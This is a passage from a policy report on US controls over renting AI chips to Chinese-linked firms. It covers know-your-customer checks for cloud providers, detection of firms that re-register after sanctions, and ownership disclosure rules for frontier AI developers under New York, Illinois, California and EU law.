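| A Singapore company that a nominee holds for a Chinese group | Yes, if the group is its real parent | Perhaps not |
| A new Malaysian company founded by the owners of a sanctioned Singapore firm, with no owner in a covered country | No | No |

In the last case, suppose the Singapore firm had diverted chips to China and its owners, all Singaporeans, then started a new firm across the border. They could truthfully answer every question about headquarters and ownership and still pass.

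BIS can put such a company on the Entity List or send suppliers an "is informed" letter, which tells them individually that they need a licence for a particular customer. Both depend on an official having made the connection. If the Malaysian company wants to buy chips instead of renting them, it also needs one of the five-country licences, so BIS can at least review the company before delivery. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider the effect on national security, the quality of the country's export controls and the country's cooperation on enforcement. BIS could consider an applicant's history under national security, but does not list it as a factor.

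Even the question about ownership is less settled than it looks. WilmerHale and several other firms describe covered companies by their headquarters and ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies that people or entities in those countries own or control. Take a Singapore start-up whose only shareholder lives in Shanghai. It has no parent company, so on the narrower reading it is not covered, while on Jones Day's reading it is. Holland & Knight think that BIS's note on customer checks treats control, as well as ownership, as part of what makes a company an ultimate parent. A cautious data centre will probably treat the start-up as covered. The uncertainty arises partly because BIS expects data centres to check for any ownership or control from a covered country, while the licence requirement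 itself refers to headquarters and parents. (The Affiliates Rule, still in suspension, would not help, since it concerns companies owned by listed parties.)

### Did BIS have the power to do this?

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It took this view in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not be able to regulate cloud services under existing law.

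The argument for BIS is that it is regulating the chips. A chip that leaves the United States remains subject to American controls, and BIS has often restricted what foreign owners may do with exported goods. On this view, a data centre that starts to serve a covered company has put the chips to a forbidden use, even though it does so by selling a service. The Vanguard USA, quoting TechCrunch, reports that BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

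BIS's legal case looks strongest for new shipments, since selling chips to a foreign data centre is plainly an export. It looks weaker for chips that a data centre already owned when the rule came out, because BIS has to argue that a change of tenant is a transfer. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority and that it is unclear whether the existing statute supports all of it.

BIS's claim about the older test is also open to challenge. For years BIS told the industry that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, but it now says that doing so has in some cases violated them since 2023. A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a reasonable complaint.

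The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt. The House has passed it, but the Senate had not by 27 November 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. According to Singh, Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill would give the government wider control over cloud services and could expose providers and their customers to legal action.

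The government was divided about the rule. BIS said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

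### The case for the rule

Supporters point out that an AI developer needs computing power but does not need to own the chips. A model that a Chinese company trains in Malaysia is as capable as one it trains in Shenzhen. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the export controls. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer defended the November rule as a way to close off indirect access through smuggling or rented data centres.

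This argument is strong if the aim is to limit how much computing power Chinese developers have, because they can still rent it if only purchases are controlled. It is weaker if the aim is to keep chips away from particular users, such as the Chinese military, because an operator can monitor a tenant and cut off its access. BIS requires licences for such services instead of banning them, so it can still approve some tenants under supervision.

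### Sellers who refuse every Chinese customer

Companies that sell Nvidia's chips have gone much further than BIS requires. According to Singh, again relaying CNBC, they have told neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to exclude Chinese firms entirely if they want to keep buying. The rule lets a data centre rent up to 757 H100s to covered companies without a licence, as long as those companies use no more than half of the data centre's capacity. The sellers' warning would also exclude a Chinese university that wants 64 H100s (about 1 million TPP, or 8% of the threshold).

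The formula for when a regulator should refuse an applicant, q > C / (C + H), also works for a seller deciding whether to refuse a data centre. Here q is the chance of a violation, C is the profit the seller would lose by refusing, and H is what a violation would cost the seller. If C is $1 million and H is $20 million, the seller should refuse when the chance of a violation is above about 5%. But if another buyer is waiting and will pay nearly the same price, refusing might cost only $50,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.25%. CNBC's sources said that sellers seemed to be looking for other buyers for chips they had meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. Refusing could become more expensive if demand for chips falls, and investors have recently been nervous about neoclouds.

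The seller's C leaves out what the refused customer loses, so sellers will refuse more often than a regulator weighing both sides would. Refusing all Chinese tenants is also easier than screening them, because the data centre then doesn't have to measure their TPP, work out whether to add their totals together, or monitor what they train.

Some supporters of the rule may not mind if providers refuse all Chinese customers, because that means less computing power for China, but it makes screening harder. A Chinese company that rents openly leaves a record with the provider. If no provider will take it, the company may give up or use chips in China, but it may also rent through a front company in a third country. Investigators looking for sanctioned firms behind front companies would then also have to sort through ordinary businesses that could lawfully have rented a few dozen chips.

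Excluding Chinese customers also does not screen out the Malaysian company in the earlier example, which has no Chinese owner. A seller that focuses on nationality might even check such a company less carefully.

BIS could relieve some of the pressure when it revises the rule after the comment period. An operator that cannot tell whether its Chinese tenants have 4.7 million TPP or 14.2 million has a good reason to refuse all Chinese tenants, so the most useful change might be to explain how a data centre should add up the access of separate customers.

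## Designing checks for cloud compute buyers

BIS now expects data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers, but it hasn't given them a procedure. Researchers have been designing such procedures since 2023, mostly so that governments would know who was training the most powerful AI models. These need some changes before data centres could use them to recognise a sanctioned firm under a new name.

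### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted bank KYC to companies that rent out computing power. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Under their scheme, the US government would set a threshold of computing use, and providers would have to do four things for customers above it:

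1. Identify the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners, and check the answers against government registers.
2. Keep records, including records of customers they turned away.
3. Report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, such as those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.
4. Cut off a customer if the government tells them to.

The power to cut off access is their main reason for preferring controls on renting to controls on chip sales.

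Egan and Heim measured the threshold in total operations, meaning all the calculations a customer's chips carry out. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at the customer's data. The starting level would be roughly what it took to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Two months later, their comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), supported a higher figure of 10²⁶ operations, which they calculated would take at least 48,000 H100s running for 60 days.

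That is 2.88 million chip-days. A customer with 758 H100s, just enough to cross BIS's line of 12 million TPP, would need more than ten years to use that much compute. So a threshold meant for a dozen leading AI developers would miss most of the customers that the November rule covers.

More recent proposals are closer to what BIS needs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), written shortly before the November rule, proposes checks designed to enforce export controls. In high-risk cases, exporters would collect details of owners, directors, intended use and sites, then search five government lists. Independent auditors could confirm that the exporter had done this, and cloud providers would report how much computing each customer used. The paper rates these stricter KYC checks as moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer could still get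 past them. The researchers based this rating on their judgement rather than a test.

Neither proposal's list of questions asks whether the customer's owners used to run a company that a government sanctioned or a provider cut off.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers already know about their customers, using providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers.

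| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, cards, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, but the work runs less efficiently |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The customer's code and data | No | Not applicable |

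The provider therefore has reliable information about how much computing a customer uses and much less reliable information about who the customer is.

A cloud provider can also make an informed guess about a customer's type of work from usage patterns. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and produces heavy traffic between them, with little data entering or leaving the cluster. Running a finished model for the public sends answers to many different internet addresses, and demand usually drops at night where the users are. If a company says it serves customers in Brazil but its traffic drops during the Chinese night, the provider has good reason to ask why.

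Software can make some of these distinctions automatically. In one test that Heim and colleagues describe, it recognised AI workloads of ten designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly created the test data themselves, on a few types of hardware, and even a 5% error rate can cause many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 workloads, 10 of them large training runs, and the software gets 5% of each kind wrong. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other workloads, so only about 16% of the flagged workloads will be large training runs.

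Customers who disguise their work would make this worse. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers sometimes train large models with low-precision numbers, so even without evasion, low precision doesn't show that a customer is only running a finished model.

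In a KYC check, a workload classifier is mainly useful for testing whether a customer is using the compute as it claims. Even a perfect classifier would not identify a re-registered firm, since honest companies train models too.

### A check in six steps

The check below combines these proposals with the questions they leave out about a customer's history. It applies to every account and becomes stricter as the customer rents more compute.

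| Step | Information needed | Who has it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light check on every account | Name, registration number, means of payment | Customer, company register, bank | A new firm has genuine papers and a clean name |
| 2. Full check on larger accounts | Owners, directors, lenders, purpose, resale customers, other compute accounts, earlier companies | Mostly the customer | Nominees and false answers |
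| 3. Match against predecessors | Details of sanctioned firms and closed accounts | BIS, other providers, the provider's own files | The provider can search only its own files and public lists |
| 4. Decision | Results of the first three steps | The provider | Staff want the sale |
| 5. Monitoring | Chip-hours, traffic, logins, payments | The provider | A reseller hides the real user |
| 6. New check after a change | New owner, director, payer, use or size | Customer, company register, the provider | The customer doesn't report the change |

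Egan and Heim also suggested a light check for everyone and a full one above a threshold. For export controls, the full check should start well below the legal limit of 12 million TPP, since a provider that waits until a customer reaches the limit has no time left to investigate. The threshold could be a quarter of the limit, or 3 million TPP, which a customer would cross with its 190th H100. According to Egan and Heim, customers in 2023 usually had to negotiate with a provider to get more than 512 AI chips. A customer that wants fewer may never have to explain itself unless the provider asks.

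A threshold of 3 million TPP would impose costs on small providers, because 190 H100s reach it and fit into 24 servers, and many small cloud companies rent out more than that. Egan and Heim argued that their scheme would affect only a few customers of companies like Microsoft and Google, which can afford it, but that argument doesn't hold at this threshold. Heim and colleagues accept that new duties could keep smaller firms out of the market.

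The cost of a check has to be compared with the size of the account. Suppose a full check costs $10,000 and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A customer with 190 H100s pays about $277,000 a month, so the check costs less than 4% of the first month's revenue. For a customer with eight H100s, it would cost 86% of that month's revenue. The cost is therefore a strong reason to have two levels of check, but a fairly weak reason to exempt larger customers.

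Small providers could also buy the research from a screening company. Avellar and Grunewald suggest this for exporters, but warn that these services are only as good as their data. If most providers use the same service, an evader missing from its database will pass most providers' checks.

The most useful question a provider could add to the full check is whether any owner, director or senior engineer has, in the past five years, helped run a company that a government sanctioned or that a chip seller or cloud provider refused or cut off. CMS asks Medicare applicants a similar question. As with Medicare, a false answer would itself be grounds to reject the customer or close the account.

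A cloud provider that has doubts about a customer has more options than a chip seller. For example, it can rent the customer 50 chips for three months, forbid resale, and see whether the customer uses them as described. Someone outside the sales team should decide how to handle the customer. If the provider refuses the customer, it should give the reason and a chance to respond, although a full explanation would teach an evader which detail to change next time. The provider could reasonably name the earlier firm it linked to the customer without listing every detail that matched.

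The sixth step is needed because a customer can change after it passes screening. The owners of a sanctioned firm could buy a small company that has had a cloud account for years, then ask for 20 times as many chips. A contract can require customers to report new owners, but the provider should also treat a sudden increase in the chips requested, a new payer or a switch from running models to training them as a reason to question the customer again. It should also repeat the predecessor match whenever BIS lists new companies.

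### Details that could identify a returning buyer

A Malaysian company may have a new name, registration number and address, and no Chinese owner, yet belong to Singaporeans who used to run a firm that diverted chips. To recognise it, a provider needs details that stay the same when the owners set up a new company.

| Detail | How distinctive it is | Why honest firms might share it | How an evader avoids a match |
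|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's date of birth and identity number | Very | One person may own several firms | Uses a nominee |
| Bank account or card | Very | A parent company or reseller pays for several customers | Opens a new account |
| Lender or main investor | Varies | Large banks and funds back many firms | Routes the money through another company |
| Delivery site | Weak for a building, strong for one locked cage inside it | Data centres house many tenants | Moves |
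| Chip serial numbers | Very | Firms sell used servers | Relabels the servers |
| Login keys and devices from an earlier account | Fairly | Outside engineers work for several firms | Replaces them |
| IP address | Weak | Firms share offices and networks | Uses a private network service |
| Main end customers | Strong if there are only one or two | Big customers have several suppliers | Adds a reseller in between |

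Egan and Heim's list of identity details already includes dates of birth and government identity numbers, which would help a provider tell apart people who share a name. Providers could also match login keys, the files that engineers use to connect to rented servers. People tend to reuse these keys, so finding one engineer's key on a new company's account would be a good lead.

A bank account is very distinctive but easy to replace, so checking it will not catch a careful evader. The best evidence comes from things the owners want to keep. A re-registered bus company keeps its buses and drivers, and a compute business is likely to keep its chips, engineers and paying customers. A provider that can't identify the owner behind a nominee might still notice that the new firm has the same chief engineer and the same single large customer as the old one.

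Checking serial numbers helps only when the applicant already owns chips, for instance because it runs a data centre and wants to buy more. If its chips include some that went missing from the Singapore firm, that directly links the two businesses, though the seller still has to rule out an honest second-hand sale. Serial numbers on labels are easy to fake. In the Super Micro case, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Advanced AI chips also contain a unique cryptographic key that can be used to verify the chip's identity over a network and is much harder to copy than a sticker.

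These checks all require details about the old firm as well as the new one, and the provider usually doesn't have the old firm's. The Entity List mostly gives names and addresses. BIS may have directors' details from licence applications and serial numbers from inspections, while the old firm's previous provider holds its bank account details and login keys. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed the company, but a cloud provider could not have looked that up without access to Nvidia's records.

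### A customer with three providers

Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 900 H100s, or 14.2 million TPP. It rents 300 from each of three unconnected providers, so each provider sees about 4.7 million TPP, or 40% of BIS's limit. As long as the company uses no more than half of any provider's chips, nobody needs a licence.

Egan and Heim knew that customers might split their orders to stay below the threshold, just as some bank customers make several smaller deposits because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim proposed that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Under BIS's limit, the 50% warning would come at the 379th H100, so this company would not trigger it at any provider.

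Heim and colleagues were fairly optimistic that developers would struggle to evade a compute threshold by splitting their purchases among providers. They argued that a new generation of AI models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it, and few providers are big enough. This argument is a good one when applied to frontier training runs, but it doesn't apply to 900 H100s, which many pairs of providers could supply between them.

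The table shows how many providers a customer must use to exceed 12 million TPP if every provider reports accounts above a certain size to a common register.

| Providers report accounts from | Most H100s a customer can rent without a report | Providers needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP | 757 | 2 |
| 6 million TPP | 378 | 3 |
| 3 million TPP | 189 | 5 |
| 1.2 million TPP | 75 | 11 |

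A lower reporting threshold makes it much harder to avoid reporting by splitting compute across providers, but it also puts many more honest customers on the register. A threshold of 3 million TPP would catch the company with 300 chips at each provider if someone combines the three providers' reports.

**Provider-only checks.** Each provider can ask the customer what other computing power it rents, which takes little effort and doesn't require competitors to share information. But a dishonest customer can leave out the other two accounts, and none of the providers can check. Monitoring doesn't help much either, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers become less accurate when a customer spreads training across providers.

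Providers could compare their lists of larger customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform like the one American banks use to share signs of fraud. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, which finds the customers that two lists have in common without revealing the others. In one version, each provider encrypts its own list, then the other's encrypted list. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so a company on both lists ends up with the same code on each. The providers can then add up what that company rents from each of them.

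This protects privacy quite well, but it only matches identical entries, so it will miss a customer who uses three companies with three registration numbers. Comparing the owners' identity numbers would fix that, unless each company lists a different nominee as its owner. A provider could also misuse the system by adding companies it doesn't serve, to find out which of them are a rival's customers.

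Competition law is another obstacle, since competitors who share customer information may break it. Egan and Heim want guidance for compute like that for cybersecurity, noting that American authorities have said a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats would be unlikely to raise concerns. A register of refused customers would be harder to defend than one of large accounts. If one provider wrongly refuses a start-up and the others copy its decision, the start-up may be unable to rent chips from anyone.

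**Reports to a government body.** Providers could instead report their larger accounts to BIS. Heim and Egan think one-way reports would ease the competition problem, because providers would learn nothing about one another. BIS could also compare the reports with its licence applications and investigations, which no provider can see, so this is the best of the three designs for finding a returning firm.

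Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's total computing use twice a year, but a total doesn't show how many chips the customer rented at once. A company that rents 300 chips from each of three providers in turn, for two months each, uses the same total as one that rents 900 chips at once for two months. Only the second company exceeds 12 million TPP. BIS would need the number of chips and the rental dates, and would need them more often than every six months, because a short rental could end before the report arrived.

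A government register poses the largest security and privacy risks. It would show who is renting AI chips and on what scale, which would interest both hackers and foreign governments. Foreign customers may also distrust it. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that Europe's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with privacy rules.

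BIS could limit these drawbacks by collecting data only on accounts above 3 million TPP, and only the details it needs for matching. When it finds a link between accounts at different providers, it could tell each provider to investigate the customer without naming the others.

BIS would also have to decide which accounts to count together. It should combine them only if it has evidence of a link, such as a shared controller or payer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises inspectors to assume that all of a cloud provider's customers could be working for one actor. That may be sensible for a treaty between rival states, but in an ordinary market it would put nearly every large provider over the limit.

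Even then, finding the link wouldn't make the arrangement illegal. The November rule counts a customer's chips together only if the data centres are connected, and these three aren't. BIS would have to change the rule or tell each provider in writing that this customer needs a licence.

### Customers who go elsewhere

A customer can avoid all of these checks by renting from a provider outside the scheme. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that countries need common rules, possibly with access to advanced chips as a reward for joining. The November rule already works a little like this, because it applies to American chips in foreign data centres. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though, and it will do little about operators that use smuggled or Chinese chips.

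Evaders also have many data centres to try. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, although only a minority had AI chips. Much smaller sites would also do, since a cluster of 758 H100s needs about one megawatt. The experiments with shell companies showed that an evader needs to find only one careless seller.

Driving refused customers to other providers would still have some value if those providers were more expensive, less reliable or easier for investigators to watch. Nobody knows how many customers would move, and Heim and colleagues list this as a subject for research. Meanwhile, chip sellers can make moving harder by checking the data centres that accept these customers.

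### Getting providers to look

A cloud provider earns money from every customer it accepts and may lose a large account by asking awkward questions, so it has an incentive to avoid close screening. American banks had the same incentive. According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive, which increased the need for better checks.

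The incentive to report falsely is even stronger when the provider and the customer are closely connected. Heim and colleagues worry about AI developers that own their data centres or have a financial partnership with their provider, since both sides gain from a false report. They suggest a whistleblower scheme and licences for providers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want governments to be able to halt large training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), they propose that regulators inspect providers' KYC records and usage logs.

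Inspectors who look only at the files will see only the customers the provider chose to record. Avellar and Grunewald deal with a similar problem among chip exporters by comparing the exporters' KYC reports with shipping records, so that a large sale without a report stands out. The same idea works for cloud providers. Suppose a provider has bought 2,000 H100s and reports customers who use 1,400 of them. The other 600 may be idle, used by the provider itself, or rented to a customer it hasn't reported. Electricity records can help show whether they are idle, because busy chips use far more power.

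Avellar and Grunewald would give much of this work to private auditors accredited by BIS, which has too few staff to do it alone. But if the provider chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to look too closely. BIS could reduce that conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself and repeating a random sample of their audits.

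## Screening new frontier AI developers

Cloud providers can decide who rents their chips, but not who may train or release a frontier AI model. That is up to regulators, who have only just started to ask who owns the developers. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require the largest developers to name their owners. Neither state's disclosure rules give regulators the power to reject a developer because of its past conduct.

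### What developers have to disclose

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Only a "large frontier developer" has to register, meaning one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in September 2026 that registration would begin in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The registration portal is now open, and developers have until 1 January to register, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

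The registration section of the Act, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a developer to give its business names, its addresses and three contacts. If it or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must also list:

- everyone who owns at least 5% of it
- everyone who owned at least 5% of it or "its predecessors" in the past five years

A developer that is listed on a stock exchange, or whose parent is, only has to name owners of 50% or more. Many listed companies have no such owner, although US securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% to identify themselves.

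The reference to "predecessors" is promising, but the developer only has to name a predecessor's former owners, not its managers or the penalties against it. The section also doesn't define "predecessor". Suppose a man who owned 40% of a penalised laboratory puts a new one in his sister's name. His name goes on the form only if the new laboratory accepts that the old one was its predecessor. If it claims to have no predecessor, the state has to find the connection itself.

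New York could fix much of this without a new law. The statement must contain whatever information the state's AI office requires. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, may consider extra reporting requirements. The department could probably add a question about managers and past penalties by regulation.

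A developer needs a current statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the section doesn't let the office reject a complete statement because of who is named in it. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against developers that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

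Illinois copied most of this. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires developers to list the same current and former owners, but to renew the statement every year instead of every two. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text that the state senate passed, starts the audits in 2028 and applies them to the developer's safety framework and reports, not its ownership statement.

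Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and the attorney general can seek penalties, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The law does not require developers to register. In 2026 the state added two laws about the people who check AI developers. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 mentions procedures for ending an auditor's registration. An auditor removed this way could also try to return under another name.

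Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of finding that its model meets the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also supply technical documents about the model, but the Act doesn't require it to disclose its owners' compliance records. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

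| Law | Owners | Managers | Predecessors | Past violations | Can the regulator refuse entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 5% and above (50% if listed) | Contacts only | Former 5% owners | No | No stated power |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 5% and above (50% if listed) | Contacts only | Former 5% owners | No | No stated power |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | No | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |

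### How finance checks the people behind a firm

Financial regulators have long asked about people's records. FINRA, the self-regulator for American stockbrokers, reviews every new brokerage before it opens. Under its Rule 1014, FINRA presumes that it should refuse an application if the firm or anyone associated with it has a record of certain regulatory penalties, criminal cases or dismissals for misconduct. The applicant can overcome the presumption by showing that it meets the admission standards, including that FINRA has no information suggesting that the applicant may evade the rules.

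This still leaves brokers who worked for an expelled firm but were not penalized themselves. In 2013 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 5,000 brokers from expelled firms who were still selling securities. FINRA's "taping rule" deals with such brokers without banning them. If at least a fifth of the brokers at a larger firm have worked for a disciplined firm in the past three years, the firm must record all its brokers' calls with customers. Different thresholds apply to small firms.

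Research on financial advisers suggests that misconduct follows people from firm to firm. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), covers American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

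Banning everyone with a record would still miss most misconduct. If the 7% of advisers with a record offend at five times the average rate, they account for roughly 35% of new cases, and advisers with clean records account for the rest.

A better model improves screening only to a limited extent. *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015), by FINRA economists Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, uses brokers' records to predict who would harm investors. The fifth of brokers rated riskiest by the model accounted for more than 55% of the harm. Used as a screen, the model would have a recall of about 55%, compared with 20% for choosing the same number of brokers at random. But to achieve that recall, FINRA would have to exclude a fifth of the industry, including many brokers who never harmed anyone.

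In *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham studied mergers between brokerages, which gave advisers new colleagues they had not picked. They estimated that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among co-workers. This gives a regulator some reason to look more closely when a whole team moves from a disciplined firm, even if most of the team have clean records.

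Britain's financial regulators use a broader "fit and proper" test. The most senior managers at banks and many other financial firms need the regulators' approval before they start work. The regulators consider honesty, integrity, reputation, competence and personal finances, and the new employer must get references covering six years. The test's effect on misconduct is hard to measure because nobody can see how a refused manager would have behaved.

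FINRA can do all this because it has a central database of brokers' jobs and disciplinary records going back decades, but AI regulators have nothing similar.

### A penalised laboratory starts again

Suppose a regulator bars a laboratory, Old Lab, from releasing models for a year because the lab hid safety incidents. Old Lab's two founders own 30% of it each. They start New Lab, keep 20% each and sell the other 60% to new investors. New Lab buys Old Lab's code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), takes over its compute contract and hires 80 of its 200 staff.

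New Lab passes an ownership test like OFAC's, because Old Lab owns no part of it. It would pass even if the regulator had barred the founders by name, because together they own only 40% of it. Under a business-continuity test, New Lab counts as Old Lab's successor, because it has the same product, code and computing power, and many of the same people. An affiliation test like Medicare's also links the two companies, because the founders ran both and owned large stakes in both.

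The tests give different answers for other companies connected to Old Lab:

| New company | Ownership test | Business-continuity test | Affiliation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Lab | No link | Link | Link |
| A rival buys Old Lab's weights and code at a market price but hires none of its managers | No link | Probably a link | No link |
| A former Old Lab director builds a laboratory from scratch with a new team | No link | No link | Link |
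| Old Lab sets up a 60%-owned company to sell medical software | Link | No link | Link |

The ownership test misses New Lab, the company the regulator most wants to stop. Each of the other tests catches New Lab but also catches at least one company that may be harmless. Of the four companies, only New Lab fails both the continuity and affiliation tests, so a regulator could refuse only companies that fail both. It would also need evidence of intent to evade, as FMCSA does for trucking companies. If New Lab paid a token price a week after the ban and plans to release the model that the regulator blocked, it will struggle to give an innocent explanation. The founders could still defeat the affiliation test by using nominees.

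At first, New Lab might not have to tell New York who owns it. Suppose it opens in March 2028 and earns $200 million that year and $700 million in 2029. Counting only its own revenue, it would become a large frontier developer in January 2030, 22 months after it opened. Until then, it would have to report serious safety incidents but not its owners.

New York and Illinois count the revenue of affiliates, which could make New Lab "large" from the first day. But these laws define affiliates as companies under common control, as does California's law (text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). The founders' 40% may not give them control of New Lab, depending on who appoints its board. It is also unclear how either state would treat Old Lab's revenue if Old Lab had closed.

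The laws may have another gap. They define a frontier developer as somebody who trains a frontier model or starts to, so if New Lab only runs the weights it bought, it can argue that it hasn't trained anything. New York could reply that its daily penalty applies to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a disclosure statement, but the main duty to file falls on large frontier developers.

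### Why shared staff is weak evidence

The founders of new AI companies often come from existing ones, because few people know how to train a frontier model and most of them learned at a handful of companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral, and OpenAI's former chief scientist and former chief technology officer have each started a laboratory, but none of these founders was trying to escape a penalty.

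A shared founder proves little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the odds that a new laboratory is Old Lab's successor are 1 to 50 before anyone checks its staff. Suppose also that every real successor has a former Old Lab executive among its founders, as does one in five honest laboratories. Finding such an executive then multiplies the odds by five, to 1 to 10. Those odds might justify asking the company questions, but not refusing it.

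Shared staff can even mislead screeners, because people who object to how a laboratory handles safety are among those most likely to leave it. A safety researcher who reported hidden incidents and the executive who ordered staff to hide them would both count as shared staff. It makes more sense to ask what each person did at the old laboratory.

The share of people who moved, and when they moved, is better evidence than a few names that appear at both companies. If 80 people, including the managers responsible for the violation, join New Lab in the month after the ban, they probably did not all decide to leave independently. FINRA's taping rule similarly relies on a share, and it requires closer supervision, which suits evidence that is suggestive but far from proof.

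### Weights, code, data and hardware

Model weights are the best evidence of continuity. Two models trained from different random starting weights end up with very different weights, even if they share the same design and training data. A fine-tuned copy usually still closely resembles the original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 openly available models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. It also presents a test that still works when somebody deliberately rearranges the weights to hide their origin.

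New Lab could get round this test by training a new model on the old one's answers, a technique called distillation. The new model's weights would not match the old one's, but much of the old model's ability would carry over. The test would still make restarting harder, because distillation takes time and computing power.

Code is easier to disguise, because laboratories use many of the same open-source tools and AI systems can quickly rewrite the rest. Training data also overlaps heavily, because developers collect much of it from the same websites. Old Lab's customer conversations or privately commissioned data would be far more distinctive, but an investigator would need access to New Lab's files to find them. Sharing a cloud provider is weak evidence of a connection, because honest laboratories rent hardware from the same few companies. A contract transferred directly from Old Lab to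 New Lab, which the provider has on file, is much stronger evidence.

An independent examiner has to make these comparisons. Comparing weights requires both models, and Old Lab may have deleted its own by the time New Lab appears. When a regulator penalizes Old Lab, it could require the company to leave a copy of its model with a secure outside examiner. New York and Illinois don't require anything like this in their disclosure statements. Illinois auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, but only to check compliance with the safety framework and reporting rules.

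Employees may be the best witnesses, because New Lab's engineers know whether they are running Old Lab's model. Illinois protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report that a developer has broken the law, and filing a false ownership statement would count as breaking it.

### Whether a regulator should be able to refuse

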